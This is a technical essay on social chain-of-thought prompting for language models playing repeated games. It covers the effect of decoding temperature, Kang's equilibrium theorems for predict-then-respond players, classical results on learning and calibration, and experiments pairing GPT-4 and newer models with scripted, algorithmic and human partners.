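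For a player who answers the likeliest move, the corresponding limit is 1 minus that move's probability, or 0.4 here. This limit is never worse than the one for answering a random draw, because the largest of a set of probabilities is always at least the sum of their squares. In this stag hunt, though, answering the likeliest move gives a worse result than answering a random draw, despite its better limit.

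### Drawing a strategy and drawing a move

In an appendix, Kang argues that SCoT "can be viewed as a special case of PS-BR". For deterministic decoding, this contradicts the paper's definitions. With the two hypotheses above, a player using myopic PS-BR hunts the stag in 60% of rounds, while a player using deterministic SCoT hunts it in all of them. Kang is more careful in the main text, distinguishing point predictions from mixed beliefs and proving the result about SCoT by a different argument. Later in the appendix, Kang also describes SCoT at temperature zero as point estimation and reserves the name "myopic PS-BR" for the version with a sampled prediction.

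That narrower claim is nearly right. SCoT at temperature 1 draws a move, while PS-BR draws a strategy. This difference has no effect in the current round if every strategy on the list gives a definite next move, because drawing a strategy and reading off its move selects each move with its probability under q. If a strategy itself randomises, the two methods can give different results. The players in the table below all expect Stag with probability 0.6, but for different reasons.

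| What the player believes about its partner | Loss from drawing a strategy | Loss from drawing a move |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always Stag, 40% always Hare | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% always Stag, 50% hunts the stag one time in five | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Certainly picks at random, with Stag at 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the last row, PS-BR has only one hypothesis to draw, that its partner randomises 60/40. Its best response is to hunt the hare, and both its loss and the bound in Lemma 5.6 are 0. A SCoT player with the same knowledge still draws Stag 60% of the time and loses 0.36 points on average, so the bound for PS-BR doesn't cover it. The lemma applies to sampled SCoT only if you treat each move as a separate hypothesis, which brings the bound back to 0.48. PS-BR can also choose the hedge M, provided one of its hypotheses is that the opponent mixes L and R.

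Kang checks the paper's learning assumptions for short menus of deterministic strategies. One is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Others alternate or repeat a cycle. On these menus, sampled SCoT is myopic PS-BR, but not full PS-BR, which counts later rounds. A partner who always cooperates and a partner who plays grim trigger both cooperate next, so predicting "cooperate" doesn't tell a SCoT player which partner it has. But the first never punishes defection, while defecting against the second ends all future cooperation.

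Decoding also matters in Kang's implementation of PS-BR. The prompt tells the model to score each listed strategy from 0 to 100, convert the scores into weights and "sample exactly one final label from those weights". At temperature zero the same history always leads to the same label, so that call must use a nonzero temperature to produce a random draw. Kang's code can also skip the model and calculate the likelihood of the opponent's past moves under each strategy. It then draws a strategy with a weight proportional to that likelihood raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature, which is the same rule used to sample tokens.

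### Players who sample in game theory

Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, describe a player who acts on a tiny sample. She tries each of her actions once, in reality or in her head, and then chooses the one with the best result. This resembles Kang's second prompt, which asks the model to imagine the outcome of J and of F. But SCoT compares both actions against the same predicted move, while Osborne and Rubinstein's player may meet a different opponent move in each trial. For example, player 1 in the Battle of the Sexes may have a partner who chooses J with probability 0.4. A SCoT player who responds to one predicted move, sampled with that probability, chooses J 40% of the time. Osborne and Rubinstein's player chooses J 52% of the time, because she chooses it whenever trying J yields 10 points and in half the cases where both trials yield nothing.

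In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura tested a version closer to SCoT. Their player draws a fixed number of the opponent's moves and best responds to the sample, as in the averaging rule above. In both versions, the players are in equilibrium when their choices reproduce the frequencies they sample from.

Applied to the stag hunt, this idea gives an odd result. If both players answer a single draw, each hunts the stag exactly as often as the other does, so any shared frequency sustains itself. If both average three draws, a shared frequency of 0.6 leads to 0.6³ = 0.216, then to about 0.01, and they end up hunting hares for 3 points each. If both take a majority vote of three, 0.6 leads to 0.65, then 0.72, and eventually to both always hunting the stag for 4 points each. Averaging is the better rule for one player facing a partner with fixed habits, but here a pair of voters does better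 than a pair of averagers. (Starting from 0.4, the voters end up with hares too.)

Randomness also makes a player harder for an adaptive opponent to predict. A player using fictitious play best responds to the tally of the opponent's past moves, so anyone who knows the tally can work out the player's next move. In matching pennies, an opponent who does this can win every round, even though the player would have won at least half of them by always showing whichever side the opponent showed more often. A SCoT player at temperature zero has the same weakness if the opponent can run the same model on the same history.

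Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, analysed a simple fix for fictitious play. In each round the player tosses a fair coin for every past round and best responds to the opponent's moves in the rounds that come up heads. They proved that, whatever the opponent does, the player's average regret against the best single action in hindsight falls to zero or below over time. This property is called Hannan consistency, and plain fictitious play lacks it. The player has to toss new coins each round. If it reuses the first toss for each past round, an adaptive opponent can exploit this and make the player's total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

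This is a poor argument for SCoT with a single sampled prediction. Li and Tewari's player averages about half of the history, so its sample becomes more accurate as the history grows. A player who responds to a single draw loses 0.36 points a round against the 60/40 partner in the stag hunt, no matter how long they play. The proof for adaptive opponents also requires that the player's probabilities depend only on the opponents' past moves. A SCoT prompt also lists the model's own past moves, so the model's probabilities may depend on those too.

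### Temperature zero in practice

Akata and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so the likeliest-move rule describes their prediction step well, though not perfectly. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper, quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". The paper traces the variation to the way servers group requests into batches, which can slightly change the numbers calculated for each request. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. When it switched to software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. According to *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), an experimenter can get exactly repeatable results by running an open model locally with such controls, or by storing and reusing the model's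 responses.

When the answer is a single letter, these small errors have only one chance to change it, and they can do so only if the two options are nearly tied. But the likeliest-move rule is most sensitive near a tie, and in the stag hunt a changed letter there makes a difference of about a full point. A changed letter can also change the rest of the game, because both models may read a different history in every later round. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports this kind of compounding in ordinary conversations, where models stayed highly unreliable even at temperature 0.

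Temperature zero can also make a model look like a better forecaster than its probabilities warrant. A model that gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of 0.6 in every round is right 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 100% of the time at temperature 0. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning about this kind of bias, with a true-or-false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

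### Models that fix the temperature

Many recent models don't let an experimenter set the temperature to zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to the model card on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Claude Sonnet 5 is more likely to mislead an experimenter because it ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A program written to run SCoT at temperature zero would still run with Sonnet 5, but the predictions would be random draws.

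The restriction on sampling settings usually goes together with reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. In a table that a user compiled in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* guide, users can switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

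A fixed temperature of 1 also randomises the second SCoT answer, the choice of action. If the model gives the best response to its prediction a probability of 0.9, it picks something else one time in ten, while at temperature zero it would always pick the best response. It may therefore be best to sample the prediction several times and choose the action deterministically. A program can do this even with a fixed-temperature model by calculating the best response from the payoff table, much as Kang's PS-BR code evaluates candidate strategies without querying the model.

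When a model reasons before predicting, the randomness in its prediction can come from the reasoning rather than the final answer. Suppose the model's reasoning concludes 60% of the time that the partner will hunt the stag and 40% of the time that it will hunt the hare, and each time the model ends up almost certain of its answer. The prediction is still a 60/40 draw, but an experimenter who looked at the probabilities of the final letter in a single run would see about 99% for one move and conclude that the model had hardly any doubt. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes the general effect. Each token constrains the ones after it, so at any temperature above zero a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

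At temperature zero, a model that reasons first may not predict the move with the highest total probability. The software picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always lead to the most probable conclusion. Suppose the reasoning can start in three ways, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the first always leads to Hare and the other two always lead to Stag, Stag has a total probability of 0.60, but deterministic decoding takes the first opening and predicts Hare every time.

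For these models, the practical way to estimate q is to run the prediction prompt many times and count the answers. If the true split is 60/40, the most common answer in 25 runs is the more likely move about 85% of the time. If the split is 51/49, it takes almost 7,000 runs to reach 95%.

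## What has been proved about players who predict and then respond

A SCoT player can lose points in any single round, but it sees another of its partner's moves each time, so its predictions should improve. Kang's main result about the method, Theorem 5.11, is about the long run. If every player predicts the most likely move, chooses a best response to it, and learns to predict how the game will go, then with probability 1 their moves form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round from some point on. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumption that the players learn.

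### From a grain of truth to an equilibrium

Suppose player 1 begins with a list of strategies that player 2 might be following, and a probability for each. After every round, player 1 updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability that the strategy gave to player 2's actual move, then rescaling them to add up to 1. If a strategy gave that move zero probability, its own probability drops to zero and stays there.

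Updating can lead a player to the truth only if the player initially thought the truth possible. Under the grain-of-truth condition, a player's initial belief gives positive probability to everything that can happen in play. The two-player version in Kalai and Lehrer's discussion paper is slightly stronger and easier to picture, requiring each player to give positive probability to the strategy the other has actually chosen.

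David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian forecaster who meets this kind of condition ends up with the right probabilities for the whole future. Statisticians call this merging. Kalai and Lehrer applied the idea to repeated games in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993).

If the partner is deterministic, there is a simpler proof that the predictions become right. Let w be the probability the player initially gives to the partner's actual strategy. At any point in the game, the player's initial belief gave the partner's moves so far a probability of at least w. That probability is the product of the probabilities the player gave to each move just before it was made. Whenever the player's likeliest-move prediction is wrong, the actual move had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product falls by at least half. It can't fall below w, so the player makes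 at most log₂(1/w) wrong predictions in the entire game. That means at most three wrong predictions if eight strategies are equally likely at the start, and at most nineteen if a million are.

This limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A partner who plays J for 500 rounds and then switches to F can cause a mistake in round 501. Kang's theorem doesn't give a length for the wait either.

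The rest of the proof uses the fact that every player follows a deterministic rule, so the history of play determines everyone's next move, even if the players don't know it yet. As a player's forecasts merge with actual play, the probability it gives to the true next move approaches 1. Once that probability passes 1/2, the true move is the most likely one, so the player predicts it correctly. When every player predicts correctly and chooses a best response to its prediction, each is best responding to the others' actual moves, so their moves form a Nash equilibrium.

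Kang defines a strategy as a rule from histories to moves, and counts player 2's way of learning as part of that rule. If player 2's initial belief, updating and choice of reply are all fixed from the start, then so is its strategy, however much its moves vary. This is Kang's response to theObjection that the argument may look circular because player 2 changes its behaviour as it learns about player 1. But player 1 then has to give some probability to player 2's whole rule, including player 2's beliefs about player 1.

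Theorem 5.11 doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the Battle of the Sexes, the equilibria include both players always choosing J, both always choosing F, and the two taking turns between J and F. In the stag hunt, both players hunting hares forever is also an equilibrium, even though it gives them 3 points each and they would get 4 each by hunting stag together.

Kalai and Lehrer's players best respond to their whole belief and consider their payoffs in later rounds. They end up playing approximately as they would in some equilibrium of the repeated game, but Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that their play may stay far from every exact equilibrium. SCoT players reach an exact equilibrium, but only of a single round.

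### The result for sampled strategies

Kang's Theorem 5.9 is the counterpart for myopic PS-BR, in which a player draws one hypothesis about its partner's strategy and best responds to it for the current round. Its slightly weaker conclusion is that, for any ε > 0, there is a round after which no player could gain more than ε in expected payoff by changing its current mixture of moves.

This theorem requires more than merging. Suppose your partner in the stag hunt tosses a fair coin every round, and your belief is spread evenly over all infinite sequences of Stag and Hare. You correctly forecast a 50% chance of each move in every round. The best response is Hare, which earns 3 points, against an average of 2 for Stag. But if you draw one sequence from your belief and respond to its next move, you play Stag half the time and lose an average of half a point per round, however long you play.

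Kang therefore adds two requirements. The player's list of hypotheses must be finite and include the partner's actual strategy. As the game goes on, nearly all the probability must settle on hypotheses that give the player's moves the same expected payoffs in the current round as the true strategy. If the remaining hypotheses have a combined probability of 0.05, the player loses at most 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it can choose a worse move only when it draws one of them.

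The requirement about probabilities adds little to the requirement about the list. If a hypothesis keeps giving next-move probabilities that differ from the true ones by some fixed amount, Bayes' rule eventually eliminates it. Any remaining hypothesis gives almost the true probabilities, so a player who responds to it loses almost no payoff.

Putting the partner's actual strategy on the list is much harder. Suppose both players in the Battle of the Sexes consider only "always J" and "always F", with equal probability. In round 1 each draws one of these hypotheses at random and responds by playing the same letter. Half the time they choose different letters, say J for player 1 and F for player 2. Each is now certain that the other will repeat its move, so both switch to match, and in round 2 each sees the other make a move it had thought impossible. Neither player was following a strategy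 on the other's list, because "draw a hypothesis and respond to it" is neither "always J" nor "always F".

In an appendix, Kang checks the corresponding conditions for full PS-BR, using lists of eight deterministic strategies. The check assumes that the partner follows the cooperative strategy on the list from the first round, so it doesn't cover a partner who is still drawing hypotheses of its own.

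Neither theorem covers every version of SCoT. Kang notes that the proof of Theorem 5.11 fails if opponents actually randomise, as a model does when its temperature is fixed at 1.

### Games where both players can't be right

In matching pennies, a SCoT player wins a round exactly when it predicts its opponent's move correctly. When two SCoT players meet, exactly one wins each round, so exactly one predicts correctly. Over 1,000 rounds they make 1,000 wrong predictions between them, so at least one player is wrong 500 times or more. But a player who gave any positive probability to its opponent's actual strategy could make only a limited number of mistakes. At least one player must therefore have given its opponent's actual strategy zero probability.

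Theorem 5.11 is true here, but its assumptions can never hold, so it implies nothing about what the players will do. The same is true of any game without a pure-strategy equilibrium.

Kang excludes matching pennies at the outset with a condition from Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. It compares two amounts for each player:

- the most the player can secure with a definite move if the other player best responds to it
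- the least to which a hostile opponent can hold the player, if the player knows the opponent's mixed strategy and best responds to it.

The condition excludes a game if every player can secure less with a definite move than the amount to which a hostile opponent can limit them. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a definite move secures 0 and a hostile opponent can limit a player to 1/2, so the game is excluded. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 can secure 10 by choosing J, since a partner who best responds also chooses J. A hostile partner could limit player 1 to about 4.1, so the game is not excluded.

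Kang describes the condition as excluding games without a pure equilibrium, but some of those games satisfy it. In one version of the inspection game, a worker gets 2 by working, and by shirking gets 4 if the employer doesn't check and 0 if the employer does. The worker can therefore guarantee 2, and an employer who always checks can hold the worker to 2. Because these amounts are equal, the condition doesn't exclude the game. But the game has no pure equilibrium, and two deterministic SCoT players can't both learn to predict each other in it.

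### Two players who each expect the last move again

A simple way to predict is to assume the other player will repeat its last move. Suppose both players in matching pennies do this. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, shows whatever player 2 showed last, and player 2 shows the opposite of whatever player 1 showed last. If both open with heads, the game goes as follows.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
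|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Player 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Player 2 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Player 1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Player 2 |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | Player 1 |

The players cycle through all four outcomes. Each outcome occurs a quarter of the time, as it would if both players tossed fair coins, so an observer who only counted outcomes would think they were in equilibrium. Yet either player could win every round by noticing the pattern. Player 1, for example, knows that player 2 is about to show the opposite of player 1's last coin, and could show the same side.

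The Battle of the Sexes does have pure equilibria, but if two players who predict this way open with J and F, they swap choices every round and never reach one.

A better prediction by just one of them would end this. After three rounds, player 1 might notice that player 2 always copies player 1's previous letter. Having just played J, player 1 predicts J for round 4 and plays J again. Player 2 copies the J, and they match from then on. But if both players instead notice after round 3 that the other has been alternating, they fail again. Player 1 expects player 2 to move from F to J and plays J, while player 2 expects player 1 to move from J to F and plays F. Both have correctly identified the other's past pattern, but in responding to it, each breaks the pattern the other was relying on.

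### Nachbar's impossibility results and Norman's way round them

One might hope to avoid such failures by giving the players open minds, with beliefs that cover a wide range of strategies. Nachbar (1996) found an obstacle, which is that prediction and optimisation can conflict. A later version of the result, in Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), shows that for a large class of repeated games no beliefs can meet three conditions at once. Norman's account of them is roughly as follows. There is a set of strategies for each player, and

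- the players can learn to predict play, whichever strategies from the sets they follow (learnability)
- each player's set contains a strategy that is a best response to its own belief, whatever happens (consistency)
- the sets are diverse, so that if player 1's set contains some rule, player 2's set contains one that answers it move by move in any fixed way, such as always choosing the other letter.

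The Battle of the Sexes belongs to this class. Suppose player 1's set contains "always J". By diversity, player 2's set then contains "always F". If they play these strategies, learnability requires player 1 to learn to expect F every time. But a player who expects F should choose F, so "always J" stops being a best response. Norman explains the proof this way and uses Nachbar's term "evil twin" for such an opponent. Any deterministic rule has an evil twin in these games. Norman says the conflict disappears essentially only when the stage game has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than the alternatives.

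Norman replies that the evil twin in a coordination game also hurts itself. A partner who always chose F against "always J" would score nothing, and would stop if it too were learning and optimising. Players who optimise therefore need to be able to learn only the courses of play that optimising players would produce. Norman calls this condition optimizing learnability and proves that it is enough for play to approach a Nash equilibrium. The condition is compatible with diverse sets of strategies in many coordination games.

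In matching pennies, the twin profits from mismatching and has no reason to stop, so the impossibility remains, at least for players who care little about later rounds.

A SCoT player can also learn to predict its partner without a grain of truth. Suppose player 1 thinks that its partner chooses J with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The partner always chooses J. After n rounds, player 1 gives the next J a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one round and 11/12 after ten, so its predictions are right from round 2 onwards. But before the first round, it gave a run of n Js a probability of 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows. It therefore gave "J forever" zero probability, which means there was no grain of truth. Theorem 5.11 still applies if the partner is also a SCoT player who learns, because the theorem requires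 only that the players learn to predict. Kang assumes a grain of truth in a separate corollary, as one way to guarantee that they do.

The same belief would fail against a partner who alternated between J and F, however long the game lasted. Norman shows that suitable beliefs exist for some games, but this gives no reason to think that two language models, prompted separately, will have them.

### Why the theorem gives no cooperation

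In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to either prediction, so two SCoT players that correctly choose their best response will both defect from round 1. With Kang's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and −5 for the other player), they satisfy Theorem 5.11 immediately and earn nothing in any round.

Grim trigger can support cooperation with these payoffs when δ, the probability of another round, is at least 2/5. If the players instead return to cooperation after three rounds of mutual defection, the punishment is milder, so δ must be slightly higher. A defector gains 2 points now and loses 3 in each of the next three rounds, so cooperation requires 3(δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 2, or δ of at least about 0.42.

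A SCoT player takes none of this into account. It predicts only its partner's next move, but the reason to cooperate is that its own move will affect the partner's later ones.

Kang calculates the lowest δ that supports a cooperative pattern in each of the paper's five games. Besides the games already described, these include a promotion game, in which two brands take turns cutting prices, and a lemons game, in which a seller can pass off poor goods as good ones. Games with the same temptation to deviate can have different thresholds for δ because their players punish deviations differently.

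| Game | Cooperative pattern | Gain this round from deviating | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Same letter, fixed or in turns | None (a loss of 7 or 10) | 0 |
| Promotion game | One brand cuts its price while the other doesn't | 1 (0 instead of −1) | 0.16 |
| Lemons | Seller offers high quality, buyer buys | 1 (4 instead of 3) | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 2 (5 instead of 3) | 0.40 |
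| Samaritan's dilemma | Helper helps, recipient works | 1 (0 instead of −1) | 0.50 |

The threshold is zero only in the Battle of the Sexes, where every move in the pattern is a best response for the round. Two SCoT players can take turns there if each comes to expect it. In the other four games, some player has to turn down an immediate gain to follow the pattern, and a SCoT player with a correct prediction never does. Kang also simulated all five games to test whether they divide this way.

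Kang proves that under full PS-BR, which takes later rounds into account, play ends up close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The result assumes that each player carries out the plan it has selected, even though the rule has it draw a new hypothesis every round. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Planning ahead makes cooperation possible, but whether the players cooperate depends on their beliefs about each other.

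### Guarantees for players who forecast probabilities

The results above depend on players' initial beliefs. Other results require only that players' forecasts be calibrated, a standard that statisticians apply to weather forecasters. In the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that if every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves and best responds to them each round, the outcome frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire randomly draws a combination of moves and privately tells each player which move to make, and no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In the Battle of the Sexes, the umpire could toss a fair coin and tell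 both players J or both players F, which gives each an average of 8.5 points. Players who alternate between these two outcomes produce the same frequencies without an umpire.

The proof averages player 1's forecasts over the rounds in which it chose the same action. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1 chooses J only when it forecasts a probability of at least 7/17 that its partner will choose J. Its average forecast over the rounds in which it chose J is therefore also at least 7/17. Because the forecasts are calibrated, this average matches how often the partner actually chose J in those rounds, so J was a best response to the partner's actual behaviour in them. The same argument works for F, so player 1's choices meet the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

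This argument fails for a SCoT player even if its belief is calibrated. The player chooses F whenever it thinks J is less likely than F, so its belief in J could average 45% over those rounds. The partner would then choose J in 45% of them, and J would have been the better choice for the player. If we instead treat the printed letter as the forecast, it is a forecast of 100%, which is calibrated only if the letter is almost always right.

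Calibrated forecasts can also miss patterns over time. In an example from Foster and Vohra, both players in matching pennies forecast a 50% chance of heads every round. Heads and tails then look equally good, and both players break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player wins every round. The theorem excludes this case by requiring players to break ties the same way every round.

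No deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every possible sequence, a result that Foster and Vohra credit to Oakes (1985). With two moves, an opponent who knows the rule can defeat it by playing heads whenever the forecast for heads is below 50% and tails otherwise. Heads then comes up in every round with a 30% forecast and in none with an 80% forecast, and every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

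Foster and Vohra solve this problem with a randomised forecasting method that is calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does. The opponent may know the method but can't know which forecast the player is about to draw, such as 49% or 51%, so it can't reliably choose the move that makes the forecast wrong. This guarantee is much safer than one based on a grain of truth, because a player can obtain it alone and doesn't have to start with suitable beliefs. But it is also weaker, because it covers only long-run frequencies and not the moves in any particular round. It also doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no player would follow an umpire's advice to cooperate.

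A deterministic forecast can still meet a looser standard called weak calibration, which counts nearby forecasts together, using weights that change gradually instead of sharp cutoffs. An opponent then gains nothing from the difference between 49.9% and 50.1%. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a process in which all players choose their moves using one public forecast of this kind. The outcome frequencies approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, such as both players choosing J in half the rounds and both choosing F in the rest. SCoT players have no public forecast, since each model makes its own prediction and the other never sees it.

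Players can also reach correlated equilibrium without forecasting. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by making a different move in the past rounds where it made its current one. The larger this regret, the more likely the player is to switch. Two mismatched players in the Battle of the Sexes both regret their moves, but each switches at random, so they may not switch together. If each switches with probability 0.2, there is a 32% chance that exactly one switches, which makes their moves match.

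### What an opponent gains by knowing the rule

An opponent who can run the same model on the same history can beat a deterministic SCoT player in every round of matching pennies, so the player's regret grows with the length of the game. No deterministic rule avoids this, however well it predicts other opponents, so any method that guarantees low average regret against every opponent has to randomise.

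In a coordination game, an opponent can get the better share without a copy of the model. Player 2 in the Battle of the Sexes can choose F every round. If player 1 uses SCoT and learns to predict this, it will also choose F, so player 2 gets its favourite outcome and 10 points a round, while player 1 gets 7. This counts as a success by the standard of Theorem 5.11, since both players are best responding. But player 1 gets less because it correctly predicts and adapts to a partner that ignores it.

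## Experiments against scripted opponents and human partners

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues tried the prompt on GPT-4, first with partners that follow a fixed script, such as always choosing F, and then with people. The results are now dated, because the paper's five models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) are from 2022 and 2023 and answered without reasoning first. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on models in use in 2025, with opponents that adapt.

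### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

Akata and colleagues first had models play each other in 1,224 ten-round games in which each player had two options. GPT-4 did best overall. It earned 87% of the most it could have earned in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, but only 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. They then paired GPT-4 with three scripted partners in the Battle of the Sexes. One always chose option J, one always chose option F, and one alternated, starting with the option its partner preferred.

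As player 1, GPT-4 chose J in all ten rounds against the alternating partner. Their choices matched in five rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points. Perfect turn-taking would have given it 85. Akata and colleagues changed the letters, replaced points with dollars or coins, and told GPT-4 that it was in a cooking competition or working on a joint project, but it still did not alternate. When they shifted the payoffs step by step until F was its better option, GPT-4 went from always choosing J to always choosing F.

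GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves even while failing to follow them. When asked for the partner's next move during play, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the researchers presented the same game as one between two other players.

With SCoT, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5. Over the ten rounds, it chose J seven times and matched its partner eight times. Choosing J for five rounds and then F, J, F, J, F would produce those totals, with mismatches only in rounds 2 and 4. That sequence earns GPT-4 71 points and raises its partner's score from 35 to 65.

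Akata and colleagues describe this game in their text. The article also gives results for GPT-4 as player 2, who prefers F. In that role, SCoT did worse with the alternating partner. The table shows how many of the ten rounds ended in a match.

| Scripted partner | Player 1, plain prompt | Player 1, SCoT | Player 2, plain prompt | Player 2, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always J | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
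| Always F | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Alternates | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The largest gain, which the paper's text doesn't mention, came when GPT-4 was player 2 and its partner always chose J. Without SCoT, GPT-4 never chose J and earned nothing in ten rounds. With SCoT, it chose J every round and earned 70 points.

These totals also show SCoT's first move. At temperature 0, the model should make the same first move whenever it gets the same first prompt. In both seats it matched the always-J partner ten times and the always-F partner nine times, so it must have opened with J, missed the always-F partner in round 1, and matched it in every later round. An alternating partner is harder to match because a player who expects the last letter to repeat is wrong each time. A few rounds of this would explain the three matches out of ten for player 2, although other sequences would fit too.

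When two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT played each other, both chose J in all ten rounds instead of taking turns, so one scored 100 points and the other 70.

The players' choices matched in 49 of the 60 rounds in the table with SCoT and in 36 with the plain prompt. This is a real improvement, but weak evidence for a general claim. Every rate in the article's results for this game is a multiple of 10%, as one ten-round game per pairing would give, and repeating a game at temperature 0 would mostly produce the same result. The changes of letters, currency and story tested whether GPT-4's failure to alternate was robust, but not whether the improvement from SCoT was.

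### Playing with people

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order, with 20 seconds for each choice. The researchers told them that each opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One group played against GPT-4 with the plain prompt in both games, and the other played against it with social chain-of-thought prompting in both. After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a person. They received £3 plus up to £2 depending on their points.

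In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored about 0.74 points more per round against GPT-4 with SCoT than without it (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). The pair also matched more often, with a regression coefficient of 0.33. If that is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, it would raise a matching rate of 50% to 58%. The score gain is consistent with this increase. If the two letters are equally common, a match gives the participant 8.5 points on average, so 0.74 points per round corresponds to roughly nine extra matches in a hundred rounds.

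These are the participants' scores, and GPT-4's own scores could have changed differently. Without the prediction prompt, a model that keeps choosing its preferred letter may lead its partner to give in, which earns the model 10 points a round. A model that predicts its partner's move and adapts is a better partner, but it may get the higher payoff less often.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants' scores did not differ between the groups. The Bayes factor was 0.2, so the data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. But both players cooperated slightly more often under SCoT (coefficient 0.24, interval 0.05 to 0.42).

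The predict-then-act operator does not explain that small rise, because a player following it always defects, so joint cooperation would be zero. Either GPT-4 was not maximising its points for the round, or the second prompt led it to consider something besides those points. Another of Akata and colleagues' tests suggests that good information about the partner does not by itself produce cooperation. They told plain GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round, and GPT-4 defected throughout, as a best response requires. GPT-4 did cooperate again after a defection when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

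People more often took GPT-4 for a human when it used SCoT. The direction of this result is probably right, but the reported statistics appear to contain errors. The estimate of 0.54 lies outside its printed confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42. The article gives the same interval for joint cooperation, so this looks like a copying error. The z-value of 8.31 also seems too large for two guesses from each of 195 people. An analysis that counted each guess ten times, once for every round, could explain it. Counting each guess once would reduce the z-value to about 2.7, which is still fair evidence of a difference.

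### An employer that learns

Unlike the scripted partner in the Battle of the Sexes, the opponent in Sohail and colleagues' main experiment is an algorithm designed to anticipate the model's moves. They play a version of the inspection game, with the model as an employee who works or shirks and the algorithm as the employer, who inspects or doesn't. The employee's payoffs in each round are as follows, in cents for models and points for people.

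| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50 | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 |

The employer algorithm is based on a learning rule that earlier researchers fitted to human play. It tracks how often the employee works, accounts for how its own moves affect what the employee expects, and adds some randomness. If the employee keeps shirking, the algorithm therefore inspects more and more often.

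Each game lasted 150 rounds, and the prompt showed the model the last ten. Sohail and colleagues ran about 50 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 with each prompt, all at temperature 0. They ran 100 copies of GPT-5 with the plain prompt only. Sixty-seven people played the same game. (Across both of the paper's games there were 2,099 model agents and 251 people.)

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds won | Rounds in which it worked | Rounds in which it switched |
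|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, plain | 14.2 | 28% | – | – |
| Gemini, SCoT | 22.4 | 45% | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek, plain | 18.0 | 36% | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, SCoT | 25.1 | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 18.5 | 37% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, SCoT | 27.8 | 56% | 47% | 70% |
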